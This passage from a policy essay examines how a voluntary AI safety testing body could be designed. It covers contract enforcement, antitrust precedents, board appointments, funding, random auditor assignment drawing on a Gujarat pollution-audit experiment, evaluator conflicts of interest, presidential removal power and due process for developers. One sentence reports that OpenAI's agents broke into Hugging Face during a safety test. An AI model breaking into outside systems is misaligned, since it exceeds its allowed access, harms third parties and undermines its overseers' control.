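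Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord of September 29, but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) judged the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about frontier AI governance unanswered. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others endorsed ten more principles, negotiated after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

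A SAFA contract could add something to these pledges, because a court can enforce a contract.

### What a contract can do

A membership agreement can require a developer to hand over a model a fixed number of days before release, pay fees, report incidents, let the body publish a finding and take disputes to an arbitrator. The body can sue a member that breaks the agreement. But American courts may refuse to enforce a payment for a breach if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss, and a standards body's loss when a member skips a test is hard to estimate. The agreement could instead require each member to post a deposit and set in advance how much of it the member would lose for each breach, based on costs such as retesting.

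A member that expects to fail a test can resign, so the agreement should require long notice, perhaps a year, and oblige the departing member to finish any test already under way. The body may also be unwilling to sue a company that funds it. The charter can give the power to sue to an independent director whom the members cannot remove for using it.

A company's public statements also create an obligation, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, for example by advertising a certificate they do not hold. This gives the government some power over even a voluntary scheme, if the FTC chooses to use it. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

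### Three antitrust cases

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and lets injured businesses recover three times their losses. Courts usually judge private standards by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Three Supreme Court decisions show how a standards body can face antitrust liability even when its purpose is legitimate.

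*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned exclusion without a hearing. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the Exchange but relied on private telephone wires to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires. It gave Silver no warning and repeatedly refused to say why. When Silver sued, the Exchange answered that federal securities law had made it responsible for policing its members. The Court accepted that this duty could excuse some collective refusals to deal, but only as far as necessary to make the securities law work. Nothing in that law required the Exchange to keep its reasons secret or deny Silver a chance to reply, so the Exchange lost.

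The Court narrowed the lesson in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), holding that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member without a hearing was not automatically illegal. It mattered more whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. A testing body might reach that position without noticing, once insurers and large customers insisted on its certificate. The charter should therefore require the body to give written reasons and a chance to answer before it refuses anyone membership or a certificate, and should give outsiders the same rights as members.

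*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned volunteers who misused a standards body's name. The society publishes a boiler code that most states had adopted into law. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and in 1971 it won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking the society about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The society's staff forwarded the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a reply that the staff sent out on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

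The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court still held it liable, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority and the society was in the best position to stop them. An AI testing body could make the same mistake if an engineer on loan from one lab answered an informal question about whether a competitor's model met the standard. It would be safer to bar developers' employees from drafting or signing findings and interpretations, and to publish every interpretation with the name of whoever requested it.

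*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on an electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many governments adopt. Indian Head proposed that the code allow plastic conduit (tubing that protects a building's wires), and one of the association's expert panels approved the proposal. It then needed a majority vote of the members at the annual meeting. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association, attend and vote no. They paid the recruits' expenses and directed them on the floor by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost 394 to 390. The association's board concluded that the steel makers had got around its rules without breaking any.

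Allied, the largest steel conduit maker, argued that the law protects attempts to influence government, and that influencing the code was equivalent. The Court disagreed because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. A charter can prevent this kind of packing by closing the voting roll well before a vote, counting affiliated companies as one member, and limiting any one interest's share of the votes. SAFA has a simpler problem, since its founders would not need to recruit members if they held all the votes from the start.

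A body that follows these rules can also reduce the antitrust damages it might owe. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a qualifying standards body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC of its work pays actual rather than triple damages if it loses an antitrust case over that work. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process. A body controlled by three labs would have trouble showing balance. The act does not extend this protection to the companies that take part.

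### The subscribers' lawsuit and the waiver

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement from public statements alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must do more than describe competitors behaving alike and assert that they conspired.

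A standards body could supply the missing agreement. Companies that join one sign a contract, and if the contract lets the body coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, a plaintiff can point to the contract instead of having to infer an agreement. Good intentions would not necessarily be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that argument to Congress.

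Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to discuss. Sharing a method for detecting a dangerous capability carries little antitrust risk, but agreeing on when each company will release its next model carries a great deal, and a loosely worded waiver could cover both. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

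The Justice Department already has a procedure that lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favorable letter would not stop subscribers or a rival developer from suing, but preparing the request would make the founders write down exactly what they meant to do together. A voluntary body should request a letter covering testing and incident reporting, and leave any slowdown to a public authority acting under a statute.

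### Arguments over a voluntary start

The best reason to start without a law is that nobody yet knows which tests work. During a voluntary period, the body can discover that a test is unreliable before a failed result keeps a product off the market. It can also train staff, build secure facilities and learn how long an evaluation takes. A legislature acting now would have to guess at all of this. The Washington Examiner piece makes this case and adds that models may change too fast for ordinary rulemaking to keep up.

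Speed also matters. During a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. A testing body that waited for Congress might wait for years. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that advances in the technology and a lack of consensus have made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete, according to Duball.

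But the companies that move first also set the terms for everyone who joins later. Large founders could choose tests that only companies of their size can easily afford. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, eNCA reported. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with those labs, so its complaint is self-interested, but a self-interested complaint can still be valid, as Hydrolevel's was.

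A voluntary body can also make legislation less likely. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the September accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu reported. If lawmakers adopt Sacks's view, the accord will have reduced the pressure for a law without creating any means of stopping a release. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earlier founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organization.

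Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, drew a similar warning from financial history in a September 2026 article for the Roosevelt Institute. The record of voluntary supervision in finance gives his warning some support. From 2004 the SEC supervised the largest US investment banks under a program they could join or leave as they chose. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had needed a rescue and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program, saying the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work. The episode shows that supervisors can have trouble pressing a firm that is free to leave, although the comparison is imperfect because a public agency ran the program and many banks under compulsory supervision also failed.

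The charter of a voluntary body needs an expiry date. For example, it could dissolve the body after three years unless a statute has given it a public supervisor or an independent review has published reasons for a single extension. Supporters of a voluntary start can answer that their plan is already temporary, since the Washington Examiner piece would let Congress make membership compulsory later, for five years at a time, with another vote required to renew it. That time limit protects against a compulsory regime that outlives its usefulness, but it doesn't apply to the voluntary stage, which could continue indefinitely.

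### How membership became compulsory for brokers

The Washington Examiner piece points out that Congress did not generally require brokerages to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, and says AI is now at the stage before that change. This history only partly supports starting with a purely private body, because a statute already governed the brokers' associations while membership was voluntary. In 1938 the Maloney Act let brokers form associations that registered with the SEC, which could review their disciplinary decisions. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, registered the next year. Public supervision thus began more than 40 years before membership became compulsory, whereas SAFA would start with voluntary membership and no public supervision.

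Membership was also less voluntary than it sounds. The act let the association bar its members from giving non-members better terms than they gave the general public, so a brokerage that stayed out lost the usual trade discounts. AI certificates would create the same pressure if large buyers insisted on them.

Brokers that still refused to join were largely free of this kind of oversight until 1964, when Congress told the SEC to regulate them directly. The SEC then had to write rules for and inspect a scattered group of firms, while an association did the same for everyone else. In 1983 Congress ended direct regulation and required nearly all of these firms to join the association. Direct regulation had burdened the SEC, but it had let firms stay in business without submitting to their competitors' association. An AI law could offer developers a similar choice by letting them have CAISI test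 their models instead, at the same price and against the same standard.

### Safeguards before testing becomes compulsory

Once developers must pass the body's tests to release a system, they can no longer protect themselves by leaving the program. The following safeguards should be working before then, because the body will have little reason to add them once it is indispensable.

- A statute names the public authority and gives it the power to rewrite the body's rules and to decide serious cases before a penalty takes effect.
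- The public authority, not the members, decides which models the rules cover. The Washington Examiner piece treats this as especially important because FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms and an AI body might begin with a handful.
- Any covered developer can join on published terms, with fees that rise with its size. A developer that prefers a public tester can use one.
- No company or group of companies with the same interest can carry a vote alone, and no developer's employee signs a finding.
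- The body has given reasons and a chance to reply in real disputes during the voluntary period, and an outside reviewer has decided at least a few appeals.
- Independent testers have repeated a sample of its tests, including some passes, and the body has published how often the results held.
- The body has shown that it can finish its work on time for small developers as well as for its founders. Otherwise a queue could keep a model off the market without anyone having found fault with it.
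- The compulsory regime expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it.

Hassabis's plan leaves open who would decide whether voluntary testing had worked well enough to become compulsory. The charter should set a date for this review and assign it to someone outside the companies, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. A voluntary body that fails the review should lose the right to issue certificates until it has fixed the problem.

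## Keeping the body independent of the labs and of politicians

A testing body can grow too close to the companies it tests or to the politicians who oversee it. Its charter can help keep it independent of the companies by specifying who appoints the board, who funds the body, who assigns an assessor to each developer, and which jobs staff may take after they leave. Independence from politicians is harder to protect with rules, because US courts require the government to control any private body that uses public power.

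### Who appoints the board

Founding companies are easier to recruit if each gets a seat on the board, but each company then has a governor who owes it their job, and the board grows with every company that joins. Thomas would allow this only for a transitional period. After that, the developers would jointly elect a fixed number of industry governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry ones.

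Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry also respects. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each candidate, who would then need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto a candidate, but appointments would not need its confirmation. Because there would be no sitting independent governors to vote on the first ones, the statute would name them or create a committee to select them. However, industry governors could block anyone they expected to be strict. A charter could limit this by letting the independent governors fill a seat alone once the industry governors have rejected two candidates.

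An outside foundation could appoint the board instead, as happens in international accounting. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how the accounting profession set up a standards committee in London in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. A new board replaced it in 2001. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, securities regulators gained the power to approve the foundation's trustees, who choose the board, but gained no veto over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

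A board that starts out independent can also lose that independence. A Council on Foreign Relations publication calls this "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board pays less attention to the public's priorities. A charter should therefore require governors to declare their interests every year and the board to publish their votes. Warning signs would include independent governors who almost always side with industry on disputed questions and independent seats that stay vacant for months.

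### Who pays

Credit rating shows what can happen when a company pays its own reviewer. A bond issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can take its next bond to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to study the 2008 crisis, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

Some of those ratings were probably honest mistakes about house prices, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that payment also affected ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study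 compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

A testing body has several other ways to raise money, and each creates a different dependence.

| Who pays | What speaks for it | Main danger | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays an assessor it chose | It is quick and needs no new institution | The assessor wants the next contract | Developers move to assessors that report fewer problems |
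| Members pay fees to the body | The money does not depend on Congress | A few labs supply most of the budget | A large member withholds its fee during a dispute |
| Computing providers pay a levy | It spreads the cost across the industry | Some large providers also develop models | Providers win exemptions for their own labs |
| Congress appropriates the money | The body owes the labs nothing | Politicians can punish an unwelcome finding | Money arrives late or shrinks after a dispute |
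| Donors contribute | It can start immediately | Donors may own shares in AI companies | One donor dominates or will not disclose its holdings |

Thomas prefers the levy, which providers would pass on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum as a share of spending on computing, so that nobody could cut the body's funding too far or let it grow without limit. The levy would dilute the labs' influence less than it might seem, because Google, for example, is both a large provider and a leading developer.

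Under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. The money for tools might go through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would evaluate the models. This division makes sense because a company that funded the definition of "safe" could influence every result, while funding a tool that all evaluators use gives it little control over any particular one. The proposal would also put funding and access to models in the same multiyear agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one.

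The plan does not say where the neutral money would come from. Congress could provide it, but that carries political risks. Philanthropies could too, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the evaluators' own independence standard lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, with published criteria for who qualifies as an assessor. Pooling makes it harder for one contributor to reward a particular assessor, as long as contributors have no say in who gets the money.

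### Developers that choose their own auditors

The first US law to require outside audits of AI developers lets the developers choose the auditors. Illinois enacted this law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. From January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Cooley notes that auditors must have suitable expertise and avoid specified conflicts of interest.

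But the developer can also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to the state, and no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the full version. The state would therefore find it hard to detect a weak auditor, even though the law requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy.

The White House accord of September 2026 has fewer safeguards still. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it calls for outside auditors but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed that the auditors would be hired by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump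 AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies will thus hire their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's high court had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants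 reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated the real cost for a typical textile plant at about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that came under the audit rules studied. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

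- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which covered the cost of a real audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

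The researchers also back-checked a sample of the plants that had stayed under the old system, without warning their auditors, to measure how honest the auditors' reports were. The auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7 percent of readings as over the limit, but the back-checks found 59 percent over. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

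Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen it. So the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to clean up. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison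 group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they couldn't isolate the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this comparison was not randomized. They expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, if auditors were not assigned at random, they could still win business by being lenient. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the effect might fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

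### Applying it to a few labs

The experiment gives strong evidence that the same auditors can report differently depending on who chooses and pays them. It also shows that conflict-of-interest rules, like those in Illinois, may achieve little while the client still hires the auditor. It can't predict how much the same reforms would help an AI testing body.

The Gujarat market had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants. AI testing would have half a dozen labs and perhaps as many qualified assessors, so an assessor would know it will soon draw the same lab again. A lab could also reward leniency by buying consulting from the assessor or recruiting its staff. Random assignment would do little good unless the charter also restricted both practices.

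There may also be no eligible assessor to draw. Few organizations can test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and conflicts of interest might rule out all but one of them. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a charter has to specify whether a competitor's investment disqualifies an assessor. Disqualification is safer if another assessor can do the work. Otherwise, the body could use the conflicted assessor for the measurements, publish the investment, and have someone else write the conclusion.

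Measurement is a bigger problem. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment to measure the same pollutants, but two honest AI assessors may get different results because they used different prompts or tools, or because the developer changed the model between tests. Bonuses for matching the back-check could discourage assessors from looking for dangers that the standard method misses. A charter can adopt neutral assignment and central payment now, but should leave out bonuses until repeated tests usually agree.

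Finally, the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Plants that polluted at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70 percent of cases. AI developers would have less reason to respond to honest findings if the public authority never acted on them.

Concentration in the AI market might help. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent US history shows this is not enough without oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI assessor could, for instance, stay with a lab for two or three years and then rotate.

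The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an industry fee and assign an auditor to each audit. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, which they could do in Illinois. The Council on Foreign Relations plan protects the definition of safety better because it keeps industry money out of standard-setting, but it has no comparable procedure for assigning evaluators to labs. The two plans would work well together, with non-industry money funding the standards and a clearinghouse assigning the auditors.

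The clearinghouse's fee is opt-in, so the developers that most need an audit might stay out. A federal office that picks auditors could also send a harsh one to a company the president dislikes. Drawing auditors publicly at random from a qualified pool, and publishing the reasons for every exclusion, would make that harder for officials to do.

Even a modest version may meet resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered only a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

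### Which jobs staff may take

Even if a neutral office chooses and pays an assessor, the assessor may still hope for a job at the lab. The independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, includes a question about whether staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman found that the standard does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. When the nonprofit METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks comes from METR's own disclosures, but the evaluator did not have to step aside under that question.

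The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets stricter terms for organizations. Under these terms, a lab should not own or govern an evaluator that works inside it, do other significant business with the evaluator, or make the evaluator's pay depend on its findings. A charter needs similar rules for individuals, and other fields already have them. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. US heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

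Disclosure is the easiest rule to apply and deters the fewest recruits, but it leaves a conflicted evaluator in place. Recusal removes the evaluator from the case, though a small team then has fewer people to do the work. A waiting period goes further by limiting where evaluators can work after they leave. For a year after senior bank examiners leave their jobs, US law bars them from taking pay from a bank they recently examined. People with few possible employers might never join a testing body if doing so temporarily barred them from working for the largest ones. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would reduce that problem by making evaluation a stable career, with scholarships in exchange for service.

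The waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at the labs should be set by statute, because a private body may be unable to impose one by contract. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job with a new employer. The labs could instead promise not to hire evaluators, but agreements among competitors not to hire people can break antitrust law.

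Until there is one, the body can regulate its own work. An evaluator who starts job talks with a developer should report them immediately and stop assessing that developer and its competitors. If an evaluator joins a developer within a year of assessing it, someone else should recheck the work. Thomas would also have companies lend staff to the committees that draft rules, which keeps the rules up to date but means some drafters will return to a company the rules affect. Those staff should not vote on the final text. The body should publish how many of its staff leave for developers and how soon after assessing them. A cluster of departures after favorable findings would justify a wider review.

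### Removal and budgets after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect regulators by letting presidents remove them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind dozens of independent commissions. The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues for the government, and that the president must control that power.

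On the same day, the Court preserved the removal protections of Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency could not claim that tradition. A drafter should assume that the president can fire the head of any public authority that supervises the testing body.

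The Congressional Research Service lists some ways Congress might still limit presidential influence, such as requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, a supermajority vote, or set procedures before an agency acts. These requirements would make it harder for a president to push through a decision, but they could also stop the agency from acting at all. A president who wanted no AI model blocked could leave seats vacant until the commission had too few members to vote.

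Thomas would instead rely on the private board for independence. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This depends on courts continuing to treat the board as private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because a special law had created it for public ends and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

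If the testing body is meant to have a private board, its charter should not let the government choose most of the members. Congress set up the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies as a private nonprofit in 2002, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down the limits on removing them. The SEC dismissed the chairman in 2021, less than five months after a new president took office.

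Control of the budget can have the same effect as a power to fire. The Supreme Court counted the FCC's approval of its contractor's budget as evidence of government control, so a charter should not remove the supervisor from the budget process altogether. Thomas's minimum levy offers a compromise in which the supervisor could reject a wasteful item or an increase but could not cut the body's income below the statutory minimum.

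Politicians can also gain influence without firing anyone. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That does not show that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders cannot check when the reporting is informal. The charter should require the testing body to log every contact with officials about a pending finding and publish the log when the case ends.

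### Government control and distance from government

Gadinis draws the strongest conclusion from *Slaughter*, which is that every plan for an AI regulator, including the Treasury's version of FINRA, ultimately relies on an official whom the president can fire. Gadinis would instead have an independent board write standards and auditors check whether labs followed them. The labs already have much of the internal process in place. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the labs lack an outsider to verify that they followed the process.

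The accounting precedent supports independent standard-setting, but it also shows that government backing matters. The accountants' club reformed because the SEC withheld recognition, and the new board's standards bind companies because governments adopted them. The board itself does not punish anyone. An AI standards board set up the same way could define a good test, but it could not keep a dangerous model off the market.

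Under the private nondelegation principle, courts want the government to control private power, but developers, the public and foreign governments will trust a finding more if politicians could not have influenced it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that even FINRA is unconstitutional, because it exercises executive authority but the president does not appoint or remove its leaders. If courts agreed, Thomas's protected board could not keep its power to discipline developers.

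If only the board could remove its members under Thomas's plan, the supervising public authority would have no equivalent of the SEC's power to remove FINRA's board members for cause, which the Fifth Circuit counted in FINRA's favor. The charter could let the authority remove a board member for proven misconduct, after a hearing and subject to court review. Disagreement with a finding would not count as misconduct.

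A purely private standards board is the most independent of politicians but has the least power. A government commission with quorum and supermajority rules has clear authority but is still exposed to presidential influence. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) with a protected board falls between the two and carries the most legal risk, because it is a private body that has power over others while being independent of government.

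In the safest arrangement, the private body would choose its assessors by a neutral method, run the tests and issue the finding. A government official would decide whether to block a model and could order another test, but could not edit the finding.

This arrangement would not stop a president from protecting a favored company, because the official could decline to block its model. But it would leave a contradictory finding on record for Congress, a court or a later administration to use. The arrangement would be failing if officials regularly saw draft findings before the developer did, or if unfavorable findings about politically connected companies took much longer to appear than those about their rivals.

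## Running a test that the developer can answer

Even an independent testing body will sometimes get a result wrong. The developer is often the first to see why, because it knows how its model normally behaves and how the testers should have set it up. The ordinary procedure should let the developer point out mistakes before a finding becomes final, but not negotiate the result.

### The ordinary procedure

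The body should first publish its criteria, including the danger, the type of task, the limit a model must stay under, and what happens if a result is uncertain. Each test should use the version of the criteria in force on the day it starts. If a criterion is secret, developers cannot plan around it and outsiders cannot notice if it is bad. The executive order of June 2, 2026 has this weakness. Officials are to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, but the order does not publicly define the term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

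Before testing begins, the body and the developer agree on written terms of access. The terms should specify the model version, the tools it may use, whether its safeguards are on or off, who can see the results, and when access ends. The developer leaves that version unchanged until the test is over, to avoid later disputes about which model was tested.

The testers keep every prompt, output and setting, including those from runs that crashed or that they abandoned. Without those runs, a reviewer could not tell whether the testers had reported only the results they liked. The developer also needs to keep records as it works. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticizes the FRONTIER Act for not requiring such records and argues that oversight would therefore begin too late. The bill would make developers and assessors keep each report and its supporting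 material for five years. But papers gathered for an assessment may not show what the developer knew months earlier, when it decided to go ahead.

When testing ends, the body sends the draft finding only to the developer, with the part of the record that supports it. The developer might have 14 days to correct facts, dispute the method or add evidence. Because the developer could also use this time to lobby for gentler wording, the body should accept responses only in writing, publish them with the final finding, and log every change to the draft. If drafts regularly become milder without a technical reason in the log, the body has started negotiating its findings with developers.

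Someone who did not run the test then makes the decision, because testers who have spent weeks on an evaluation may be slow to see its flaws. EBSCO's reference article *Procedural due process* cites two US court decisions on this kind of separation. A 1993 Supreme Court decision requires a neutral judge from the start, while a 1980 decision lets an enforcer decide first if a neutral adjudicator can later rehear the whole case. A testing body can come close to the stricter 1993 rule by giving the decision to two or three experts from outside the test team.

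The executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

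Finally, the decision-makers give written reasons. They should state the rule, the result and its uncertainty, and answer the developer's main objections. A developer that loses needs these reasons to fix its model or to appeal.

The procedure has to fit into the time before a release. Hassabis proposes that developers share a model up to 30 days before release. If the developer had 14 days to respond and the decision took another week, the testers would have at most nine days to run the test. The body could gain time by testing a nearly finished version first and then checking what changed. It could also skip the response period when a model passes and the developer has no objection.

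### How much process the Constitution requires

The US Constitution requires the government to give people due process before or soon after it uses power against them. Due process means notice, access to the evidence, a chance to answer and an impartial decision. How much process the government must provide depends on the situation, and courts usually decide this using a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

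George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. A state agency reviewed a questionnaire he had filled in, along with reports from his doctor and an independent medical consultant. It wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended, and offered him time to send more information. Eldridge disputed one point by letter. The agency confirmed its decision, and he sued, arguing that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped his benefits. The Court weighed three factors:

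- how much the person would lose
- how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of that safeguard

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought wrongly losing them would usually do less harm than wrongly losing welfare. The agency based its decision mainly on routine medical reports. Eldridge could see the evidence and the agency's tentative reasons, and could reply in writing. If he won at a later hearing, he would receive the missing payments.

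A developer whose release the government delays has a stronger claim on the first factor, because nobody can give it back the lost months. The second factor also favors the developer, since AI tests are much less settled than routine medical reports. But if the dispute is about a badly written prompt or a tool that crashed, seeing the logs and repeating the run could settle it, while cross-examining witnesses would add little.

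The third factor also allows time for the developer to answer, because the public cannot yet use an unreleased model. The model may still pose some danger if the developer is using it internally. Together, the factors support a full written exchange before any decision to delay a release. The exchange has to be quick because it also delays the release. For a model already in use, the government's interest may be strong enough to justify acting first and hearing the developer afterwards.

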